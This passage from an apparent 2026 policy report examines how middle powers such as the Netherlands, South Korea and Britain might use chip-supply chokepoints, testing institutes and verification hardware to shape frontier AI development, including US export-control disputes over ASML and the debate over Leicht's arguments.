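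An EUV machine drops 50,000 beads of tin a second through a vacuum and hits each one with a laser pulse, according to the German laser company TRUMPF. The pulse turns the bead into plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses to carry it to the wafer. ASML's EUV machines print the finest layers of chips from the "7-nanometre" generation onwards (a trade name that no longer matches any measurement), and the newest machines also print leading memory chips. Factories can make some of these chips with DUV machines by printing a layer in several passes, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

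ASML took more than two decades to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and spent over €6 billion on research in 17 of those years. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, the company formed a European consortium in 1998 with the German optics company Zeiss and others, and this consortium later joined forces with an American one. A rival would have to repeat that work, find suppliers as good as Zeiss and TRUMPF, and then sell to a handful of customers. In January 2020, only a few companies, including Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, could make the most advanced chips.

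ASML depends on American suppliers too, which gives Washington some control over its machines. It bought Cymer, a company in San Diego, for the light source. In 2018 and 2019 American officials wanted to know whether the American parts gave them legal control over the machine. An audit found that those parts made up less than the 25% of its value required at the time, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. Washington has since found other legal routes. Brookings notes that American rules now cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, and Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* attributes Washington's far-reaching control over ASML's products to the company's American suppliers.

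### Who asked for each Dutch control

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as the chipmaker SMIC. American officials found that they could not block the sale themselves, so they held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, urged prime minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. On 18 July 2019 the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The licence had expired on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. According to Reuters, no American rule applied to the machine and the US had to persuade the Dutch, although Fortune (2024) says that American rules blocked these sales.

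| Step | Who wanted it | What the Netherlands gave up or gained | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: EUV licence lapses | Washington | Gave up a $150 million sale | None, since the government does not discuss individual licences |
| September 2023: licences for the most advanced DUV machines | Washington, after two years of talks | Gave up some Chinese sales but decides on each licence | National security and military uses of chips |
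| September 2024: licences for two older DUV models | Washington, which already controlled them itself | Took over licensing from the US government | National security and military uses of chips |
| April 2025: licences for more measuring and inspection equipment | The rules closely matched American policy | Kept licensing in Dutch hands | National security |

The 2023 Dutch rule followed American restrictions of October 2022. CNA, an American research organisation, describes it as part of an agreement that the United States negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the rule does not single out any country and requires companies to apply for permission to export certain advanced machines. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export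 controls* played down the effect, saying that customers making older types of chip could use less advanced machines.

In 2024 the Netherlands regained control over export licences for two mid-range ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States had unilaterally required licences for them in October 2023, but its rule gave way once the Dutch adopted a similar one. ASML could then apply to its own government, as its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains. According to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024), the change was expected to ease tension between the two governments. Trade minister Reinette Klever presented it as a decision for Dutch security in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*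 (2024). She may well have meant it, but the Netherlands regained the right to decide by controlling the machines that Washington wanted controlled. Tom's Hardware interprets the 2025 rules in much the same way.

Dutch governments have resisted US pressure to restrict maintenance. In April 2024 the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers already owned. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine, reports that the government still allows the work. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the government made a smaller concession that winter by partly withdrawing an export licence for two advanced DUV models, which affected a few Chinese customers.

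In January 2025 Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, described the Netherlands and the United States as "aligned" on China, but said that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected Trump to do the same (Bloomberg, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025). Five months later an American official threatened unilateral action if the Netherlands and Japan did not tighten their export controls (van Gerven, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, 2025).

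### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress proposed that unilateral action in April 2026 in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and let the United States impose its own restrictions on their companies if they did not. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) puts the deadline at 150 days. The bill names all immersion DUV machines, including models that ASML can still sell to parts of the Chinese market.

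In written answers to parliament in May, the foreign trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), explained how far the bill departs from Dutch practice. The Netherlands judges each application on its merits, and its rules do not single out any country. The bill would have officials refuse applications for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea by default, and would extend that approach to servicing machines already sold to certain customers. The bill also has a commercial aim. Its stated goal, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, is to close gaps that help China and put American producers at a disadvantage.

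China provided 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, according to the parliamentary question that Sjoerdsma was answering, and the company expects about 20% this year. ASML (2026) reported sales of €32.7 billion for 2025 and forecast between €34 billion and €39 billion for 2026, so sales to China would fall from about €10.8 billion to between €6.8 billion and €7.8 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk. At the exchange rate Brookings uses, that is about €7.7 billion, or nearly all of ASML's expected sales to China in 2026. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, about 10% of the company's 2028 revenue.

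ASML can probably survive the proposed US curbs on its sales. The AI boom has increased its total sales even as China's share has shrunk, and third-quarter sales reached a record €11.7 billion. The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. On 26 November the trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the bill passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters story cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

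The threat of countermeasures is not strong so far. In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, the same week its minister was in Washington lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). China could retaliate as well. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that month that Beijing plans, under a Chinese decree, to list foreign organisations that help apply other countries' extraterritorial laws. If ASML obeyed an American servicing ban, it might be listed.

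The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it may not be ready in time. On 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted a Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, who thinks the ASML bill is too broad and needs changes first. His objection may be partly due to Dutch lobbying, though he expects enough political support to keep limiting what China can buy.

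### Korean memory

AI processors can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses this by stacking memory chips, linking them with thousands of tiny vertical connections and placing the stack right beside the processor. Two of the three big suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American.

Memory of all kinds is scarce in 2026. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available capacity. If a Korean supplier stopped deliveries to a chip designer, the designer could not simply order more from Micron, because other customers would already have claimed Micron's output.

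A memory embargo would also hurt AI companies much sooner than a ban on lithography machines. A factory that cannot buy another EUV machine can keep making chips with the ones it has, but every new AI processor needs new memory. So South Korea could probably slow the building of AI data centres within months, if it were willing to accept the consequences.

South Korea has good reasons not to interrupt memory sales. Brookings describes the dependence as mutual, since South Korea and other allies need American processors, models and cloud services. Leading memory plants also use ASML's EUV machines, so The Hague and Washington could both retaliate through the same supplier. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China, which need American permission to bring in new equipment. The memory companies are also making a great deal of money in the shortage, so interrupting their sales would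 hurt the country's most successful exporters.

Seoul has apparently used its position in memory chips to become a valued partner, and it joined Pax Silica before the EU did. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 250,000 AI processors to South Korea's government and companies, including Samsung and SK. Memory may have helped South Korea get priority for these processors, though Nvidia also had many commercial reasons to sell them. Nothing suggests that Seoul asked for anything related to safety.

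### A sale with a safety condition

A supplier country might be able to use a chokepoint for more than keeping its exports from a rival. For example, the Dutch government could try to use ASML's sales to get every frontier developer to give an outside institute 30 days with a new model before release.

It would start with a licence, which the Dutch already require for EUV sales. The rules cover exports to any country outside the EU, so a machine bound for Taiwan, South Korea or Arizona presumably needs some form of approval. The legal grounds are narrower. Sjoerdsma describes Dutch controls as aimed at non-proliferation and at preventing unwanted end use, with national security as the deciding factor. Officials would have to argue that training an untested model is an unwanted end use, and a customer might challenge that in court.

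ASML does not deal with frontier developers. It sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to a cloud company such as Amazon, which runs them for Anthropic. A condition on ASML's sales would have to pass through each of these contracts, and the companies in the middle have no interest in how Anthropic tests its models. The same machines also print chips for phones. A memory supplier is one step closer to the developer because it sells directly to the companies that design the processors.

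A condition like "build models safely" leaves an inspector nothing specific to check. "Give this institute the model 30 days before release" is much easier to verify, because the institute knows whether and when the model arrived. But even simple conditions cause disputes. This year, after a report that American officials were concerned, ASML denied that it had sold an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch foreign ministry said it enforces its rules strictly (Reuters). Model weights would be harder to track than an EUV machine, because they fit on a few hard drives and the machine is about the size of a bus.

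The penalty would be to refuse to sell new machines or to stop maintaining those already delivered. Refusing sales would hurt ASML first, because its customers outside China paid it about €22 billion in 2025 and could keep making chips on the machines they have. Stopping maintenance would work faster, which is presumably why the MATCH Act's sponsors want to do it to China. Either penalty would punish TSMC for the actions of a company three sales down the chain. TSMC would probably complain to Nvidia, and Nvidia to its customers, and that pressure might work. But it would affect every developer who buys Nvidia's chips, including any who had complied with the condition.

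No government appears to have tried this. The closest precedents restrict who may buy. In 2025, for example, the United States required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then reversed the decision. Even those who urge middle powers to use their chokepoints often want something else in return. Chatham House suggests that countries trade their specialised products for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power.

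### What would go wrong

The United States would react. Brookings expects that even a mild joint effort by middle powers could lead Washington to put licence conditions on advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage participation, or impose tariffs on semiconductors. A safety condition aimed at American developers would be a much stronger measure. Washington could also stop American companies from supplying ASML, though that would damage chipmakers everywhere, including its own. The Dutch government has spent much of 2026 trying to talk Congress out of one bill, with no firm result yet, so it seems unlikely to start a second dispute on purpose.

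Customers would also look for another supplier. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China, which has had no legal way to buy one since 2019. If the Netherlands put conditions on American customers, the US government would have a strong reason to pay for a competitor. Developing one would take a long time. ASML needed about twenty years, and a prototype that generates EUV light is still far from a machine that can print millions of chips. If the most dangerous period of AI development falls within the next decade, a chokepoint that lasts ten years may be enough. Competition is a bigger problem for a country that hopes to keep its influence permanently.

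The Netherlands could act alone on EUV machines, but almost everything else would require several governments to act together, because the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make DUV machines and the American company Micron would gain from a Korean memory embargo. American officials have the same problem with their own controls. They call it "backfilling" when one country's companies take the business that another's have given up. Washington has tried to solve it with threats, which middle powers could not easily make against one another.

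They have trouble agreeing in any case. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica. The pact may also limit what its members can do together. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported on in August, telling countries they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and it is unclear whether anyone sent it. Its immediate target was a Chinese AI organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a group of allies that wanted to attach conditions to chip exports. The Netherlands is already working with Germany, France and the European Commission on export controls, but the purpose is to protect ASML's sales.

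A government could instead ask its company to offer earlier delivery to customers whose own clients accept outside testing, which might avoid some of these problems. Earlier delivery would be a valuable reward because ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders at the end of 2025, more than a year's sales, and memory buyers are also waiting. A reward is less likely than a ban to provoke Washington, and the company would lose no sales because it already sells everything it makes. But other customers would wait longer, and ASML might reasonably refuse to let politicians decide the order of its deliveries.

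### Hardware that checks what a data centre is doing

Someone has to check compliance with a safety condition, and the same would be true of any agreement between the United States and China to limit the training of powerful models. Neither government would take the other's word or let foreign inspectors read its most valuable models. Verification hardware would let each side confirm a few agreed facts about a data centre without seeing anything else. Some proposals use sensors outside the chips to measure power use or cable traffic. Others have inspectors rerun a sample of the work in a secure building, and others put the checking device next to the chip.

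Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a well-known design of this last kind. Each AI processor sits in a sealed case with a second, simpler processor, which checks what goes in and out against a set of rules, such as an agreed limit on the calculations in a training run. The second processor then issues a digitally signed statement that the chip has kept to the rules, without revealing anything about the model. If somebody opens the case, the device destroys its secret signing key. The chip can then no longer produce a valid statement, so the other side knows that something is wrong.

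Inspectors would still have to visit and look for cases that someone had managed to open without setting off the alarm. They would not need to check them all. If a fraction f of the cases have been opened and inspectors examine n cases chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner has tampered with 1% of them. Inspectors who examine 300 cases have a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. If the owner has tampered with only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 cases to restore the 95% chance. But 0.1% is only 100 chips, far too few to train a frontier model.

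Undeclared data centres are a bigger worry, because inspectors cannot check chips at a site they don't know about. IO+ mentions the recent controversy over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, so this danger is fairly concrete. The chokepoints could help expose such sites, because every advanced AI chip needs memory from one of a few companies and passes through one of a few factories, and these suppliers know how much they have sold. Governments could compare those totals with the number of chips that each side declares. South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would supply information for this, which is a smaller and less provocative use of their position than an embargo.

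Verification hardware is not ready, although some of its parts are already in use. Some AI chips can sign statements about the software they run, and banks have used tamper-detecting hardware against thieves for years. Verification devices, however, would have to withstand a government with excellent laboratories and months alone with the equipment. Most of the design exists only on paper or in small prototypes, and no frontier data centre is known to use it. Millions of AI chips already in use lack tamper-detecting cases, so the parties to an agreement would have to add them, rely on outside sensors or wait for the chips to wear out.

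### Who pays, and who would be trusted

Britain has the clearest public connection to this work. Staff of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state body that backs risky research, helped write the design. The blogger tomsmilton has urged the government to make verification Britain's next big AI bet, which suggests it has not yet done so. No middle power appears to have a verification programme funded on a scale close to the £240 million that Britain has set aside for AISI.

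Private funding is available but modest. The Astralis Foundation, working with the funder Macroscopic Ventures, planned to award about $10 million this autumn for work on how middle powers can make AI development safer. The foundation sees verifying agreements as one possible role for these countries. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, with decisions expected by about mid-December. Even if all the money went to hardware, it would pay for designs and prototypes, not a production-ready chip.

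The case for having a middle power build verification hardware rests on trust. American and Chinese officials would each suspect the other country's device of hiding a back door. A country without a frontier developer has less to gain from stealing a model's secrets, and its companies would lose the business if anyone caught them cheating.

But several of the countries best able to build the hardware don't look neutral to China. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China for seven years at American request. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, and Britain shares intelligence with the United States. Singapore has a better claim to neutrality because it persuaded American and Chinese scientists to sign the same research agenda, though it has less experience of making advanced chips. Switzerland might also be suitable.

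The builder's neutrality would matter less if the guard's design were public and each side could pick finished devices at random from the production line and take them apart. The builder would then need good engineers and a reliable factory more than a spotless diplomatic record. Both sides would still depend on the builder to some extent, because even a perfect inspection of today's devices would not reveal a flaw that someone slips into next year's.

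All of this also assumes that Washington and Beijing want an agreement. A middle power that builds verification hardware can make an agreement easier to sign, but can't force anyone to sign. Meanwhile, it could test the equipment at home. According to Brookings, Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and the EU has invited bids for its very large computing centres. If the owners agreed, engineers could fit sensors to the power lines and cables at these sites and invite others to try to fool the sensors.

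## The dispute over what middle powers should attempt

Few middle powers can afford all of research chairs, a testing institute, joint grants and verification hardware, so their governments need to decide what the money should achieve. Writers on AI policy published several competing answers in 2026. Some want middle powers to push American and Chinese developers towards safer models. Others think this is hopeless and want these countries to secure access to the models, use them well and protect their people from any harm the models cause.

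### The case against trying to steer developers

Leicht makes the fullest sceptical case in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, a January 2026 essay addressed to people who work on AI safety. He writes that they treat every other country as a way to influence the US and China, because companies in those two countries build the dangerous models. He thinks this approach doesn't work and does harm.

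A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US administration to take its side. The United Nations cannot impose anything when a major power objects, so Leicht expects little from a campaign there for "red lines" on AI. He respects a paper by the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI for admitting that real pressure on an ally would require middle powers to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. But each country would gain a lot by abandoning such a plan, and he cannot imagine governments agreeing to it.

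He also thinks the best moment has passed, because foreign rules work when few politicians are watching. Officials negotiate them quietly, companies set up compliance departments, and by the time anyone objects the law is hard to remove. He gives the EU's data protection law, GDPR, as an example. AI is now a prominent issue in every capital, so opposition begins before the rules are established.

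As for the harm, Leicht says American opponents of AI regulation can now dismiss safety rules as a European import. In the middle powers themselves, safety advocates ask their governments to spend scarce bargaining power for the whole world's benefit, and politicians worried about national decline stop listening. Some advocates were even reluctant to support European data centres and models because these might add another competitor to the race.

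Leicht's argument is strongest against compulsion. Nearly all his examples are laws, treaties and threats, and he does not discuss the kind of voluntary testing that AISI does, which developers have welcomed. His essay therefore does not address much of talent and research policy. But the White House's request in September, eight months later, made his argument relevant to some of it, because the request interrupted tests that the companies had already agreed to.

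The evidence that advocacy backfires is thinner. In June the Trump administration, which dislikes European regulation, asked American companies to submit new models for testing before release. Either the association with Europe did little damage, or it stops mattering once a model frightens officials. In Britain, the prime minister read parts of AISI's warning to MPs the day after he received it, which does not suggest that safety experts have lost their standing at home. But AISI is part of the government and speaks about national security, which is roughly how Leicht would like the subject presented.

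### Rules as the price of a market

Leicht's main example of a law aimed at foreign developers is the EU's AI Act. A company that wants to sell a general-purpose model in the EU has to follow the Act no matter where it built the model. For the most powerful models, that includes evaluating them and reducing serious risks. Making a separate model for Europe would cost too much, so a developer that wants European customers will probably change the model it sells everywhere, which is called the "Brussels effect".

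The EU AI Act's leverage comes from the EU's ability to deny companies access to its customers. The Act would still bind OpenAI if Germany lost half its AI doctorates. Singapore's market is too small for it to try the same approach, even if it kept every researcher it trains. The EU does need staff who can tell a thorough evaluation from a poor one, and such people are scarce.

The Astralis Foundation lists the Act first among its examples of middle powers making AI safer, as the earliest binding rules for frontier companies. Leicht concedes that the safety chapter of the Act's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can comply, is very effective. But he doubts that the European Commission will enforce it once a developer seriously objects, and he is unsure how much it adds to California's Senate Bill 53. Brookings says the European market has changed how big American technology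 companies behave, but warns that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management".

The Act also applies only when a model is sold, so it and a similar British law would probably have missed Mythos 5.1. The Act would not easily cover a model that a developer uses only internally to build the next one.

Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they surveyed outside the EU requires evaluation. Sceptics could take this as a sign that governments do not want a fight with developers, and advocates that hardly anyone has tried. The Brussels effect may also be working, so that people in Kenya or Peru get the safer model too and their governments have less reason to pass a law of their own. In that case, a count of laws would understate how far EU rules reach.

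### Resilience and adoption

Leicht wants safety advocates to help middle powers cope with AI instead. He expects criminals to target these countries early because their people are rich and their governments are unprepared. A government that cannot regulate the models has to pay for defences against them, and other countries can use those defences too. He also worries that income will move from workers in middle powers to AI companies abroad, where the workers' governments cannot tax it. Frightened governments are also a danger, because a country in the chip supply chain might use its position to try to halt AI development, even if that badly damaged its own economy.

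Three weeks later, Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, turned this into a strategy. Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI. The two argue that middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier models, but can compete and even lead in adapting them to their governments and economies. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), which summarises the paper, this leaves four problems to solve:

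- which contracts and technical arrangements would guarantee access to imported models
- how to reshape the public sector so that it can use them
- which bottleneck in the AI economy a given country could occupy
- how to support citizens as income shifts from wages to capital, and from their own economy to the countries that build AI

This changes the purpose of the researchers whom talent policy supports. The chain from a budget to a developer's decision ends in a foreign company, which may ignore the work. If the work is meant for the researcher's own government instead, the last two steps become much easier. Leicht says that many capable people who want to help their home countries end up doing US-focused work because nobody offers them anything else, and he asks mentorship programmes to make room for them. That might keep some of the people Canada and Germany are losing, but it would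 do nothing directly to make frontier models safer.

The strategy also assumes that access will last. The more a country's hospitals and companies rely on an American model, the worse a sudden suspension would be. On 13 May, Leicht predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access would soon be "scarce and selective". A month later, the US government cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable.

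### The case for influence

In its call for proposals, the Astralis Foundation starts from much the same facts. It expects AI that can automate AI research within a decade, possibly much sooner, and thinks the US or China will almost certainly build it first. It concludes that AI development is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democratic countries helps to shape it. The means it lists are the chip supply chain, data centres, independent evaluation, neutral verification of agreements, talent, and governments that can get things done.

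Besides the AI Act, their examples are Britain's institute, AISI, and the Singapore Consensus. Both show that a middle power can start something that others join. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, some of which had British help. But governments can copy an institute that hasn't changed any AI model, and only AISI has reasonable evidence of changing models, because it helped OpenAI and Anthropic repair weaknesses in theirs.

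Leicht is one of the call's six advisers, as is Yoshua Bengio. His role is consistent with his views. In January he asked large funders to issue calls for proposals on middle powers, and Astralis did so the same year. Both sides think that middle powers are weak, time is short and too few people work on the problem. Leicht also concedes at the end of his list of reasons that a middle power in a position of strength "might once again affect AI development".

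The disagreement is over how to use that strength. The call's headings go from recognising the stakes to building leverage to using that leverage to make AI safer. Leicht would presumably accept the first two, and an adviser need not endorse every heading. He thinks a country with bargaining power should use it for its own security and prosperity, and that any effect on frontier development would come later, if at all.

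### Strategies for keeping access

Most other 2026 proposals are closer to Leicht's position because they aim for access and independence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies and the drawbacks of each.

| Strategy | Example | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, Taiwan | A large bet on what the industry will need; a foreign buyer may take the company |
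| Align with one superpower | United Arab Emirates | Little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change |
| Share the work with other countries | European Union | Members have to trust each other and keep to a common line |
| Hedge by using several suppliers | Japan | Needs a lot of expertise; may make every supplier suspicious |

None of these strategies is a plan for making frontier models safer, though some would help with one. A country that specialises gains bargaining power, but aligning with a superpower makes it less willing to use that power. Britain does both in AI testing, since it specialises in evaluation and depends on American goodwill. Chatham House recommends that aligned countries seek written agreements stating when the superpower may suspend access. Britain has no such agreement with Washington about testing.

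Kazakhstan has hedged more than most. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that it joined Pax Silica and China's rival organisation because it needs technology from both countries and wants a say in the rules. The draft American letter that Reuters saw in August would rule out membership of both, so Kazakhstan may soon learn how much hedging Washington will tolerate.

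Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, where Leicht also works, think the right strategy depends on the speed of frontier progress and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four possible worlds, which they call Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the US has the motive and the ability to keep the best models to itself.

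The research organisation Forethought thinks the US needs its allies' chips, factories and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. It argues that the allies should demand equal commercial access to frontier AI in return, and comparable access for their armed forces. It also wants them to build data centres for American developers, buy shares in those companies, and use their models so widely that cutting off the allies would be expensive.

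If the US refused access, the only fallback Forethought can find is that the allies would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. In a late-stage version of the demand, they would insist on "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the US broke its promise. If all this failed, they would try to ensure that a future superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) was built to refuse any order to crush other countries.

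Forethought admits that the threat to supply China is far outside what politicians will now discuss. Binding a superintelligence in this way might require "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI", and nobody knows how to check that the binding would hold. Forethought lists pressure to pause or slow reckless AI development as one possible benefit of stronger middle powers. The drawbacks it lists are a higher risk of war, fiercer competition and more difficulty in controlling biological weapons.

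The remaining option is for middle powers to build a frontier model themselves. In a June interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The $500 billion is more than forty times the public money in the EU's tender for AI computing centres. The project would also need about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American coding agents, and the US government could withhold either. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

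### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who also want middle powers to be stronger. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra attacks the idea that Europe should offer its industry to American AI companies in return for access. She says the idea's supporters would concede almost anything, including energy and permits for American data centres.

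Leicht replies that dependence can run both ways. His earlier roadmap treats AI as a multiplier of whatever industry a country already has. If American industry produces 100 units, AI that doubles output raises this to 200. An ally that produces 50 units, also doubled by AI, raises the total to 300. Without the ally, the US would need AI good enough to triple its output. If the race with China is close, that is a strong reason to keep the ally supplied. The reason is weaker if American factories run by AI can eventually replace the ally's, which Leicht admits is possible.

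The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, offers a different reply to Leicht. He accepts that the Netherlands got almost no leverage from ASML and that having the company brought more American pressure. The US can retaliate through security, finance and trade, where no single ally can match it. He therefore wants allies to pool their chokepoints and negotiate for access together, which would cost far less than a $500 billion model. If the coalition failed, its members would have spent relatively little and gained practice in working together.

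| Objection | Reply | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot change what American developers do (Leicht) | Developers let British testers in and repaired weaknesses they found | The reply holds until Washington objects |
| Offering industry in return for access deepens dependence (Caffarra) | The US comes to depend on the ally too | In June the US cut off allies whose chip machines and memory it needed |
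| Chokepoints bring pressure instead of leverage (conceded by guywj) | Several countries together would be harder to punish | No coalition has tried |
| Allies would never really turn to China (a weakness Forethought acknowledges) | They might if they lost access for long | The June ban lasted 18 days, too short to tell |

### How long a lead lasts

Nearly every proposal includes a guess about how far ahead the leaders will stay. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* assumes that the American lead creates a small and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads. In AISI's cyber tests, the best open models were four to seven months behind comparable closed ones.

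How much a delay in access to frontier models matters depends on how fast the models improve. If their ability doubles every year, a country restricted to models four months old has about 80% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every four months, the country has half. Leicht similarly argues that a few months' head start on a new material is worth little while a factory takes two years to build, but that if AI shortens that time, each improvement helps to produce the next and the lead compounds.

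A short lead favours resilience, because safeguards on closed models then only give defenders more time. If the lead is long, a handful of companies would hold the most dangerous abilities and improving their conduct would protect everybody, which favours influence. But as Winter-Levy and his colleagues point out, the US is also most likely to restrict access when the lead is long. Outside testing would therefore be most valuable when the US is least inclined to allow it.

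Forethought's plan has the opposite problem, because it depends on a close race. If the US is far ahead of China, it needs its allies less, and their threat to turn to China is weaker if Chinese models are much worse. The allies would lose most of their bargaining power, even though access would be more valuable to them.

### Whether allies can act together

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers do better when they cooperate, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says Britain should help organise them. The columnist Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

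On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission jointly called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and check compliance, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore, which partly answers Leicht's claim that nobody has sold this agenda to smaller governments.

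Stanciuc notes that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement. The US and China are the two countries whose companies build frontier models, the UK has the strongest testing institute, and Japan is one of the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment. The statement sets out what companies and governments should do but attaches no penalties. At the time, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from Britain, and no group of allies is known to have protested.

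Withholding something together is much harder than signing a statement. The coalition that guywj describes, borrowing from an article in The Economist, would combine Dutch and Japanese chip equipment, Korean memory, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. If each of the seven governments independently had an 80% chance of refusing a tempting American side deal, the chance that all seven would refuse is about 21%. In practice the decisions would not be independent, since one defection makes the next easier. The coalition might survive some losses, because the Netherlands and South Korea alone could do most of the damage, but then those two would face most of the retaliation.

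Brookings suggests a less confrontational way to hold a group together, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would pool what needs scale, such as computing, large training runs and testing, but keep national control over how they use the results. Binding government purchase orders would discourage members from leaving, because a member that left would lose customers and access to shared equipment. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had launch customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American companies.

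A promise to buy is easier to keep than a promise to withhold, because the buyer gets something in return. So far, the September statement looks more like Gaia-X than Airbus, because it lists aims but no organisation has to deliver them.

### Whether anybody needs safety expertise

The case for specialising in safety assumes that good testers offer something the great powers cannot easily do without. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) gives a reason to think so, arguing that advanced AI will remain opaque and that authority will therefore move from the engineers who build models to the bodies that audit and certify them. The US and China cannot credibly check each other's claims, which gives technically capable countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India an opening to do it for them.

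Like verification hardware, this depends on the two powers reaching an agreement. Their presidents agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times. But an agreement could come suddenly, and training the inspectors would take more than a month.

Developers already use AISI's tests and clearly find them useful, but the interruption in September showed that they can do without them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without British tests, and as far as anyone has reported, neither launch was delayed and no customer complained. Smaller countries have even less to bargain with. Singapore has one of the more active safety institutes, yet ORF Middle East reports that in May a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament not to assume "early access to every frontier model".

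The governments that signed the September statement could create a need for testers by buying AI only from developers whose models had passed an independent test. This would combine the Brookings idea of joint purchasing with Britain's evaluation skills, and no parliament would have to regulate a foreign company. Brookings proposes its purchasing commitments for industrial and security reasons and does not suggest a safety condition, though it thinks trade rules leave room for conditions based on security. However, Washington could object, a few governments might quietly buy untested models, and officials who need the newest tools for cyber defence would be among the first to ask for an exemption.

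### What would count against each side

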